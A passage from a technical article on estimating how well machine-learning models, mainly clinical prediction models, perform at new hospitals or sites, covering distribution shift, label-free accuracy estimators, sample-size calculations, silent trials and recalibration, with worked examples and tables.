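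The estimate is correct if patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes at both sites, and if every kind of patient at the target could also occur at the source. The model itself can be wrong, because the method measures its errors and does not assume its predictions are right. Matching average outcomes is not enough. If blood pressure for given inputs has the same average at both sites but varies more at the target, the squared error will be larger there.

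Only some differences between patients affect the size of a model's errors. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a *prediction error modifier* if the size of the model's errors varies with it. In their simulation, there is a single input X, and for each value of X the outcome's variance around its mean equals X. So even a model that predicts this mean perfectly has a mean squared error of 3 at a site where X averages 3, and of 7 where X averages 7.

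An assessor can base the weights on variables that the model does not use, such as how patients were referred, if both sites record them. This makes the first condition more plausible but tends to make the weights more extreme. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled source patients (1%) are over 85, compared with 30% at the target. Each of those ten gets a weight of about 30 and everyone else about 0.7. By a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², the estimate is only about as precise as one from 105 labelled patients at the target.

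Another approach is to fit a second model on source cases to predict the loss from the inputs, then average its predictions over the target's patients. A *doubly robust* estimator combines this with weighting. Given enough data, its estimate is right if either the membership classifier or the loss model is right. It still requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to be the same at both sites.

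### Estimating prevalence from the model's outputs

Label shift requires different weights. If each outcome has the same typical inputs at both sites, the assessor weights every source case by q(y)/p(y), the frequency of its outcome at the target divided by the frequency at the source. Nobody has counted the sick patients at the target, but an assessor can work out their number from the model's outputs. Let s be the sensitivity and r the false positive rate, both known from the source. If a share d of the target's patients have the disease, the share t with a positive output is

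$$t = s\,d + r\,(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{t-r}{s-r}.$$

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each class, and the assessor solves them together. Dividing by s − r magnifies any error in t. An error of one percentage point in t becomes 1.4 points in d when the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%, and five points when they are 50% and 30%.

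Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% gives between 10% and 80% positive outputs, whatever the prevalence, so a site with 5% positive outputs has some other kind of shift. This check cannot rule out covariate shift, which allows the inputs found at the source to occur in any proportions.

### Identical data, different error rates

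Suppose the model's only input is a test result, which it returns as its prediction. At the source, 20% of patients have the condition, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The error rate is therefore 12% (4% from missed cases and 8% from false positives), and 24% of patients test positive. At the target, we know only that 45% of patients test positive.

| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
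|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 24% | 45% | 45% |
| Patients with the condition | 20% | 50% | 32.9% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 91.2% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 22.4% |
| Share of positives with the condition | 66.7% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Share of negatives with the condition | 5.3% | 18.2% | 5.3% |
| **Error rate** | **12.0%** | **15.0%** | **17.9%** |

Under label shift, the sensitivity (80%) and false positive rate (10%) are the same at the new site as at the source. Since 45% of results at the new site are positive, the prevalence is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 50%, and the error rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15.0%. Under covariate shift, the probability that a positive or negative result is wrong is the same as at the source. This is 33.3% for positives and 5.3% for negatives, so the error rate is 0.45 × 33.3% + 0.55 × 5.3% = 17.9%.

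A hospital that tolerates an error rate of 16% would accept the test under one assumption and reject it under the other. Unlabeled data from more patients at the target site would not show which assumption is right, because both predict that exactly 45% of tests will be positive. Knowing how the disease works can help the hospital choose. Label shift is the more natural assumption when the disease causes the inputs, as influenza causes fever, and covariate shift is more natural when the inputs cause the disease, as smoking causes heart disease. Without any such assumption, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

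### Why no estimator works for every shift

The example is a case of a general result that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An assessor who knows the source distribution perfectly and also knows the distribution of inputs at the target can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if the assessor's assumptions allow only one possible relation between inputs and outcomes at the target.

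If only one relation between inputs and labels is possible, the assessor can calculate the probability that the classifier is wrong on each input, then average over the target's inputs to get the error rate there.

Conversely, suppose the assumptions allow two relations between inputs and disease at the target. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities of disease for a patient with inputs x under each, and suppose they differ for some patients who occur at the target. Take a classifier that predicts disease only where a(x) is larger than b(x). It is right more often under a than under b wherever the two differ, and equally often elsewhere, so its accuracy is higher under a. But the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so any estimator returns the same number for both and must be wrong for at least one.

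No method can therefore estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift. The proof concerns methods meant to work for any classifier. For a particular classifier, the differences between the possible relations of inputs to labels may cancel out. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the two rates are equal at a certain cut-off. To rely on such a match, an assessor would still need to know which two relations were possible.

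The result also means that estimating the accuracy of any classifier at the target site is as hard as finding the best classifier for that site. An assessor who knew how the outcome depends on the input at the target site could build the best classifier by predicting the more likely outcome for each patient.

### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Weighting is difficult for images, which have thousands of inputs. Many methods therefore use only the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. The simplest, *average confidence*, estimates accuracy as the mean confidence at the target. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so this estimate is usually too high.

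*Difference of confidences* starts from the measured error at the source and adds the drop in mean confidence between source and target. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, works in three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled source cases that the model did not train on.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of those cases with confidence below it equals the error rate.
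3. Estimate the target's error rate as the share of target cases with confidence below the same threshold.

The number of cases below the threshold has to match the number the model gets wrong, but they need not be the same cases. A made-up example with ten cases from each site shows how much the three methods can differ.

| | Confidence in each case | Mean | Below 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (two outputs wrong) | 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.82 | 2 |
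| Target | 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.73, 0.80, 0.86, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.76 | 4 |

The estimated error rate at the target is 24% from average confidence, 26% from difference of confidences (20% plus the six-point drop in average confidence) and 40% from ATC.

These methods also depend on an assumption about the shift, though a less obvious one. In the medical test example, a well-calibrated model would have 66.7% confidence in each positive result and 94.7% in each negative one. Average confidence then gives an error rate of 17.9%, the same as the estimate that assumes covariate shift. In general, the method assumes that outputs with a given confidence are right equally often at both sites. This can fail even under covariate shift, because patients who are easy to classify and patients who are hard to classify may get the same confidence but occur in different proportions at the two sites.

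ATC can use other scores in place of confidence, such as negative entropy, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one label. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proved that ATC's estimate depends only on how the score ranks the cases. With two classes, nearly all common scores give the same ranking and so the same estimate. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, confidence ranks the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) equally, but negative entropy ranks the first higher.

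Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case in which ATC works. One feature always separates the classes, and a second, a shortcut, agrees with the true label more often at one site than at another. As long as the reliable feature keeps the same distribution within each class, the threshold from the source site gives the right error rate at the target site, however unreliable the shortcut becomes. If the reliable feature covers a narrower range at the target site, so that fewer cases are clear-cut, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

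### How the estimators compare

Researchers compare methods by estimating accuracy without the target labels, then using those labels to check the estimates. Garg and colleagues did this for models that classify images and text. On new versions of ImageNet, ATC's estimates with the better of its two scoring functions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences. The errors were closer on Amazon product reviews, at 1.6 points for ATC and 2.3 for difference of confidences.

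Every method did much worse when the target contained new subtypes of a known class, such as dog breeds that were absent from the training data. In that case, ATC's average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, and the average error for difference of confidences was between 21 and 29 points. The same problem arises at a hospital whose patients have a disease subtype that was absent from the source data.

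A later comparison, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 image test sets and introduces a method called FRAP. FRAP uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the confidence of the model under test, averages the two models' predictions, and measures how well the model under test agrees with the average. It then applies a threshold, as ATC does.

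| Method | Average error of the estimate (percentage points) | On handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| FRAP | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| COTT (compares outputs with the source's class proportions) | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| ATC, using maximum confidence | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Disagreement between two models | 14.9 | 25.1 |

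The last method trains a second model on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the two models disagree. It misses any error that both models make.

FRAP had the lowest average error but came first on only six of the 18 test sets. Much of its accuracy seems to come from something other than CLIP's second opinion. When the researchers replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

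The results for handwritten digits contradict those of Garg and colleagues, who also tested digit classifiers on images from other collections. In their study, ATC was wrong by 2 to 5 points and average confidence by 15 to 21, but in the later study average confidence was much more accurate than ATC. The studies used different networks, and the later one included models from several stages of training. A hospital therefore cannot safely choose an estimator by its average rank in a comparison, and without labels it cannot determine which one works best on its own patients.

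### Calibrating each class separately

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is 98% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that also estimates measures such as sensitivity and precision (positive predictive value).

Models trained on unequal classes tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities, and chooses T so that mean confidence equals accuracy on labelled source cases. This average can match even when the model is still overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. MOVAL therefore fits a separate T for each class, so that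 mean confidence equals accuracy among the cases predicted to be in that class. It also gives ATC a separate threshold for each class.

The corrected probabilities can stand in for the missing labels. If the model flags 100 patients with an average corrected probability of 70%, the expected number of correct flags is 70. Summing the probabilities of disease among unflagged patients gives the expected number of missed cases, and the two numbers together give the estimated sensitivity. The final version of MOVAL averages the results from several methods and confidence scores.

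Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. The table compares MOVAL's average estimation error, in percentage points, with that of the best existing method.

| Task and measure | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Classification: AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Classification: sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Classification: precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |
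| Outlining the heart in 2D scans: overlap with experts' outlines | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Outlining the prostate or brain lesions in 3D scans: overlap with experts' outlines | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The error fell by 36% for classification accuracy and by just over half for the outlining tasks. Li and colleagues also report a 43% reduction for "real-world classification", which matches the result for skin lesions, where the average error across seven image collections from other institutions fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points. The 6.9 comes from a version of ATC that uses maximum confidence. Another version, with a different score and no class-wise calibration, already reached 4.9, so MOVAL's improvement over that version is about 20%.

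Most of the evidence on classification comes from artificial shifts. Of the 197 shifts that Li and colleagues tested, 190 were small photographs corrupted by effects such as blur and noise, and the other seven were the skin-lesion collections. The estimates of sensitivity and precision are also far too rough for most medical decisions. A hospital cannot use a precision estimate that is typically wrong by 24 percentage points to determine whether half or three quarters of its flags are correct.

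MOVAL is designed for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. Li and colleagues warn that the two sites should define each label the same way and have similar patients, and preferably similar class frequencies. In a test with only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise calibration reduced the average estimation error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

Within these limits, a developer can set MOVAL's parameters once, which needs about 60 labelled source cases per class. A new site then runs the model on its own images and applies the parameters to the outputs, without access to the source data.

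### Radar at sea

Confidence is least useful when a model makes confident mistakes in one direction. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, using a radar on the Chinese coast. The detectors had to distinguish ships and buoys from wave echoes, which change with the state of the sea. The researchers trained each of eight detectors on a single hour of data and tested it on 70 other hours.

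They grouped these tests into bands by the detector's true error rate and weighted each band equally, so that a few serious failures counted as much as many good results. By this measure, the older methods were off by 27 to 32 points on a two-class task, mostly because they underestimated high error rates, while the new methods were off by 2 to 4 points. With five classes, the older methods were off by 31 to 38 points and the new ones by 6 to 10.

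The new methods assume that each class is about as common in use as it was in training. Suppose half of the training echoes came from targets, and in rough seas the detector confidently reports a target in 90% of cases. Estimating the error rate from average confidence would give a figure near zero. But if only half of the cases are targets, at least 40% of the outputs must be wrong. The new methods estimate the error rate as the distance between the detector's probabilities and the expected class proportions. They are closely related to COTT, which was only slightly better than ATC on photographs.

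If 90% of the echoes actually came from targets, the same calculation would give a large error for a perfect detector. Assuming stable class proportions may be reasonable for a fixed radar, but hospitals often differ in how common a disease is. In the medical test example, with calibrated probabilities, the basic version of the radar method gives an error rate of 26%, compared with 15.0% under label shift and 17.9% under covariate shift from the same unlabelled data.

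### A range of answers

Instead of choosing one assumption, an assessor can calculate how the answer changes across many. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with a number η that describes how far the relation of outcome to input differs between the sites. For a yes-or-no outcome, patients at the target have e^η times the odds of the outcome that source patients with the same inputs have. If g(x) is the probability of the outcome at the source, the expected loss at the target for a patient with inputs x is

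$$\frac{e^{\eta}g(x)\,\ell(f(x),1)+(1-g(x))\,\ell(f(x),0)}{e^{\eta}g(x)+1-g(x)}.$$

The assessor averages this over the target's patients for each plausible value of η. The medical test, with 45% positive results at the target, gives the following:

| Odds multiplied by | Implied prevalence at the target | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 32.9% | 17.9% |
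| 2 | 41.5% | 14.5% |
| 4 (label shift) | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 59.3% | 19.6% |

Covariate shift and label shift are two points on the same curve. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 4 at the source site and 1 to 1 under label shift, so label shift multiplies everyone's odds by four.

The unlabelled data give no reason to prefer one row over another. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range of η from the prevalences that are plausible at the target site. A hospital that expects between 24% and 50% of its patients to have the condition would estimate an error rate for the model of between 14% and 24%. The hospital can also start from the highest error rate it would accept. For the error rate to stay below 20%, the prevalence has to be between about 30% and 60%. Counting past diagnoses may be enough to check this, and it is easier than comparing each of the model's outputs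 with the truth.

The calculation assumes that the odds change by the same factor for every patient, so the range is too narrow if, for example, only older patients have a higher risk than at the source. The estimate depends less on this assumption when some outcomes from the target are available. If a hospital network already has outcomes for 40% of its patients, the choice of η affects only the part of the estimate from the other 60%.

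### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious assessor can ask how badly the model would perform at the worst site within some limit. One way to set the limit is by the size of a subgroup. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at the source on cases with inputs x. The worst-case loss over subgroups that make up at least a share α of the source is

$$W_\alpha=\max_{Q:\;q(x)/p(x)\,\le\,1/\alpha}E_Q[R_P(X)].$$

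To calculate it, the assessor ranks the kinds of case by R_P(x) and averages over the worst share α of cases. In the earlier image example, the worst tenth of site A's cases consists of the 1% that are badly blurred and the 9% that are slightly blurred. Their average failure rate is 1.9%, compared with 0.28% for all images.

This bound holds for every site where no kind of image is more than ten times as common as at site A, provided the failure rate for each kind stays the same. At site B, 10% of images were badly blurred, ten times the share at site A, and the failure rate was 1.36%, below the bound of 1.9%. For a site with 20% badly blurred images, the assessor would need to use the worst twentieth, which gives a bound of 2.8%.

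The subgroups must be defined by the inputs, not by whether the model was right. Otherwise, if a model fails on 12% of cases, an assessor could choose a subgroup containing a tenth of all cases, every one a failure, and the bound on the error rate would be 100%.

*Distributionally robust* bounds can also cover changes in the relation between input and outcome. They give the highest expected loss over all distributions of inputs and outcomes within a stated distance of the source. With total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, the bound is very simple. For a loss between 0 and 1,

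$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+\text{distance}(P,Q).$$

The medical test has an error rate of 12% at the source. If the distance is at most 0.05, its error rate at the target is at most 17%, whatever the kind of shift.

The analyst still has to choose the distance between the sites. Unlabelled data can establish a minimum distance but not a maximum, because outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. Here the share of positive tests rose from 24% to 45%, so the distance is at least 0.21 and the bound is at least 33%. Under label shift, the true distance would be 0.30 and the bound 42%.

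An upper limit on the distance between sites therefore has to come from another source. A developer with results from many sites can measure how far apart those sites were, but applying that limit to a new site assumes that it resembles the others, as the prediction intervals in the previous section do. Otherwise, the limit has to be based on knowledge of the new site, such as how common the disease is there or how its doctors define it. Without any limit on distance, a bound on the error rate would have to allow 100%.

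### Screening sites and raising alarms

A developer with twenty candidate hospitals and enough money to label cases at five can use label-free estimates to decide which hospitals to test first. It should include a hospital where estimated performance is good, because otherwise it would not discover failures that the estimator misses. A hospital can use the estimates as an inexpensive check before it uses specialists' time on a full test. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or more labelling when MOVAL's estimate falls below the acceptable level, when different confidence scores give very different results, or when the estimated mix of classes differs greatly from the mix at the source.

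Low estimated performance is a good reason to investigate a model, but a high estimate is only weak evidence that the model is safe. In the radar study, the older methods underestimated the error most when the detector was failing badly. MOVAL did well on the skin lesions, but its error still averaged 3.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8, across only seven collections. An estimate of 88% is therefore not enough to show that a model meets a hospital's 85% accuracy requirement.

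Label-free estimates cannot detect some failures. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, its inputs and the model's outputs stay the same, so the estimates do too, even if the model's accuracy has changed. To certify that a model meets a performance requirement at a hospital, an assessor needs either labels from that hospital or independent evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same there.

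## Testing at the site before use

A hospital can often get the labels it needs from its own records. It knows which of last year's patients turned out to have the disease, so it can run the model on their data and compare the outputs with the diagnoses. In a full local validation, the hospital first decides what result would be good enough. It then tests the model on past records, runs a trial on live data and, if necessary, adjusts the model and tests it again.

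### Setting the pass mark

Before testing, the hospital writes down which patients the model is for, when it will run, the threshold at which it will flag a patient, how staff will respond to a flag, and what results would count as a pass. If the hospital chose the threshold and the pass mark after seeing the results, it could nearly always find a combination that let the model pass by luck.

Suppose the hospital runs the model from the opening section, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, on 40 admissions a day, and 5% of those patients have the disease. Staff can expect an average of 5.4 flags a day, 1.6 of them correct, and need to decide whether they have time to handle them. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation sets such targets with clinicians before it builds a model. Its teams consider alerts per shift and the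 burden of each false alarm as well as sensitivity.

The lower end of the confidence interval should meet the pass mark, not just the estimate. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 70%. If the model detects 80% of 50 sick patients, the 95% interval is 69% to 91%, so the result is inconclusive. If it detects 80% of 246 sick patients, the interval is 75% to 85%, so the model passes.

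### How many patients the test needs

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for the number of patients, N, that a test needs. Let φ be the prevalence of the disease and SE the standard error that the hospital is willing to accept. For sensitivity,

$$N=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times(1-\text{sensitivity})}{SE^2\times\varphi}.$$

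To estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs a standard error (SE) of 0.05/1.96, or about 0.0255. Under the formula, this takes 246 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 5%, the hospital has to include about 4,920 patients to find them.

For the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E), the standard error is on the logarithmic scale:

$$N=\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi\times SE^2}.$$

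With SE = 0.1 and a prevalence of 5%, N is 1,900. If the true ratio is 1, the interval then runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. The other common measures have similar formulas, and the requirements differ widely:

| Measure and expected value | Precision | Patients needed at 5% prevalence | Of whom with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, 90% | ±5 points | 146 | 7 |
| c-statistic, 0.80 | ±0.05 | 1,580 | 79 |
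| O:E ratio, 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1,900 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value, 30% | ±5 points | 2,370 | 119 |
| Sensitivity, 80% | ±5 points | 4,920 | 246 |

Positive predictive value takes less work to measure than the table suggests, because the hospital has to confirm the diagnosis only for the roughly 320 patients the model flags.

Estimating the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme, often requires more patients than estimating the c-statistic or the O:E ratio. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, planned a new test of a model that predicts deterioration in adults hospitalised with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. An interval of ±0.05 for the c-statistic required 347 patients, but one of ±0.15 for the calibration slope required 949, including 408 who deteriorated. The rule of thumb of 100 events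 would have required only 233 patients. In simulations with 233 patients, the observed risk for a given predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from one test to the next, even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

These calculations require guesses about the result. Riley and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's published figures and then trying other values. A hospital whose patients are more alike than the developer's will need more of them to estimate the slope. If the hospital already has a dataset of fixed size, it can calculate how precise its estimates will be before paying anyone to prepare the data. Free software for these calculations includes the package *pmvalsampsize* and, for the c-statistic, the web tool *powerROC* (2025).

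### Testing on past records

Hospital staff next check that each input matches the developer's description, including its units, codes, time stamps and share of missing values. They can also run a few cases for which the developer has supplied the correct outputs. If the model's outputs differ from these, the difference points to an error in the connection between the model and the hospital's systems. Staff can find such an error without any local patient data.

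Each past case should contain only the information that staff had when the model would have run. Otherwise, scores based on later information can inflate the measured performance, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan. The hospital also has to use its own definition of the disease, applied by people who do not know the model's output.

For a rare disease, checking every record is expensive. But a hospital that checks only the flagged patients won't find the cases the model missed, so it can't estimate sensitivity. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) recommend also checking a random sample of the unflagged patients and scaling up the result to all unflagged patients.

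In the example with 4,920 patients, the model flags 664. Of the 4,256 it leaves unflagged, 49 have the disease. If the hospital checks all 664 flagged records and a random 1,000 of the others, it will find about 12 missed cases. Each represents 4.3 missed cases among the unflagged patients, so the hospital would estimate about 49 in total, give or take about 25. The estimated sensitivity for this group of patients is 80%, with an interval of 73% to 89%, after 1,664 checks instead of 4,920. Sampling adds this uncertainty to the five points that would remain even if the hospital checked every record.

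The hospital can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely if it knows where they are likely to be. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged patients have scores just below the threshold, and 40 of the 49 missed cases are among them. Checking 500 records from this group and 500 from the rest reduces the margin of error from 25 missed cases to 18. Tang and colleagues also found that directing checks towards risky groups reduced the error when missed cases were concentrated in some groups, but helped little when the risk scores were poor at locating them.

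A hospital can also check records in batches and stop as soon as the result is clear, as *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) proposes for positive predictive value. The hospital has to fix the stopping rule in advance and adjust the analysis for checking the results repeatedly, because otherwise it may stop at a batch that looks good by chance.

### Getting more from each label

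Many hospitals have a cheap but imperfect way of labelling cases, such as a language model that reads doctors' notes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap labels with a small number of expert ones. Let Z be 1 if the tested model's output was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let g be the cheap guess at Z. With L cases that experts have checked and U cases that they have not, the estimated error rate, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it, is

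$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}}g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{checked}}\left(Z_j-\lambda g_j\right).$$

With λ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average of the expert labels. With λ = 1, it gives the average guess over all the unchecked cases, corrected by the average mistake that the experts found.

Suppose experts check 300 cases and find that 12% of the outputs were wrong. The language model had marked 15% of the same cases as wrong, so its guesses are three points too high on average. Among 10,000 unchecked cases, it marks 14% as wrong. With λ = 1, the estimate is 14% − 3% = 11%. If the language model disagreed with the experts on 21 of the 300 cases, the precision is as follows:

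| Estimate | Error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone (λ = 0) | 12.0% | ±3.7 points |
| Full use of the guesses (λ = 1) | 11.0% | ±3.1 points |
| Best weight (λ ≈ 0.64) | 11.4% | ±2.6 points |

With expert labels alone, the hospital would need about 580 labeled cases to match the last row. The label-free methods in the previous section would have to assume that the language model makes the same mistakes at this hospital as elsewhere. This method measures those mistakes at the hospital, so if the 300 cases were chosen at random, the estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are. Poor guesses only reduce the number of expert labels saved. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software that calculates how many expert labels such a study will need.

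The hospital can also choose which cases the experts see. In *active testing*, a case has a higher chance of selection if the model seems likely to be wrong about it, and each selected case counts in inverse proportion to that chance. In the simplest version, with N cases in the pool, M draws and a probability qᵢ of drawing case i each time, the estimated average loss is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{drawn}}\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i}.$$

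A case with twice the average chance of selection counts half as much as a case with the average chance. Problems can arise with cases the model seemed likely to get right, because they have a low chance of selection. If the model is wrong about a case that had a tenth of the average chance, that one error counts as ten.

This is probably why active testing failed in part of the evaluation in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). On two sets of photographs, the usual form of active testing gave worse estimates than labelling cases at random, because the model that selected the cases was poor at predicting where the errors were. Adding a correction based on easily obtained predictions mostly solved the problem. With up to 500 labels, the combined method had a smaller typical error than random labelling on four numerical datasets and both sets of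 photographs, though one version only equalled random labelling on one of the photograph sets.

The savings are useful but moderate. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods across 47 combinations of dataset, cost and budget. Their method, which chooses both the cases to label and the cheap predictors to consult, gave intervals about 20% narrower than expert labels alone at the same cost. Matching that with expert labels alone would take roughly 50% more labels. Earlier methods gave intervals between 5% wider and 13% narrower than expert labels alone. These figures exclude the labels needed to set up the new method, and its only clinical test used records in which the researchers had planted errors.

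These methods reduce the number of records that a hospital's specialists must read, but they don't change how many of its patients have the disease. A test of sensitivity still needs enough of those patients.

### Silent mode

Past records can differ from the data a model receives in live use. In *silent mode*, the model runs on live data, and the hospital stores its outputs but hides them from the staff treating the patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model this way for six months and 1,052 admissions to predict how long children with heart disease would stay. Because nobody acts on the outputs, they cannot change the outcomes the hospital later compares them with.

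Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that failed when tested in silent mode. The model, built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its c-statistic was 0.90 on held-out images. In a silent trial of 523 kidney scans between August and December 2020, it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

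The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the c-statistic only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, while the new ones included PNG files, which do not. When the team saved the new images as JPEG files, the c-statistic rose to 0.85.

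The team had used those same 523 scans to search for the solution, so 0.85 was not an independent result. They retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans, in which the c-statistic was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys (missing about 2 of 75) and correctly cleared 54% of the others (about 343 of 636). But the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, so the sensitivity is less certain than the published interval of 93% to 100% suggests.

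The length of a silent run depends on how quickly cases arrive. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent run in May and June 2020 that covered 375 chest X-rays. Of these, 10.1% came from patients who deteriorated within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. A month was long enough to show that the event rate had halved, which strongly affects positive predictive value. But 38 events were too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, since an estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

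### Adjusting the model

If the model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. Let p be the original predicted risk and LP = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The updated risk p′ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha+\beta\times LP.$$

The hospital estimates α and β by logistic regression on its own patients' outcomes. With β fixed at 1, only the intercept α changes, and everyone's odds rise or fall by the same factor. Estimating β as well also corrects risks that are too extreme (β below 1) or too close together (β above 1). Two made-up updates show the difference:

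| Original risk | Intercept only (α = −0.8, β = 1) | Intercept and slope (α = −1, β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| 90% | 80.2% | 63.1% |

Neither update changes the order of the patients, so the c-statistic stays the same.

Recalibration on too few patients can make a good model worse. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model for blood clots. The 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. Because the width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of events, it would be about 1.0 with 20 events. A small hospital could then easily estimate a slope of 0.6 when the true value is 1, and adjust predictions that needed no correction. With so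 few events, it is safer to update only the intercept, or to leave the model alone unless the discrepancy is large.

PERISCOPE, a system that predicts infections after surgery, is a good example of what local data can achieve at large hospitals. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (*Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, 2024) built it at a university hospital in Leiden and tested it at two other hospitals, in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and Genk in Belgium. They then used the same inputs and procedure to train new versions on each hospital's records up to 2021, and compared these with the original on patients from 2022 and 2023.

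| Infection within 30 days | Nijmegen, Leiden's model | Nijmegen, local model | Genk, Leiden's model | Genk, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | −0.41 | −0.06 | −1.08 | −0.02 |

Leiden's model ranked patients in Genk better than it ranked patients in Leiden, where its c-statistic was 0.82, but its predicted risks in Genk were badly wrong. If the intercept is read in the usual way, the odds of infection in Genk were about a third of what the model predicted. Genk does more orthopaedic surgery on healthier patients, and its infection rate was 4%, compared with 14% in Leiden. Recalibration might have corrected most of the error in predicted risks, but it could not have raised the c-statistic at either hospital, which required retraining.

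The retraining used data from 58,575 operations in Nijmegen and 69,410 in Genk, far more than most hospitals could supply. The study compared a model from one other hospital with a local one, so it does not show how well a single model trained on data from all three hospitals would have performed. Three of the researchers work for the company that makes PERISCOPE.

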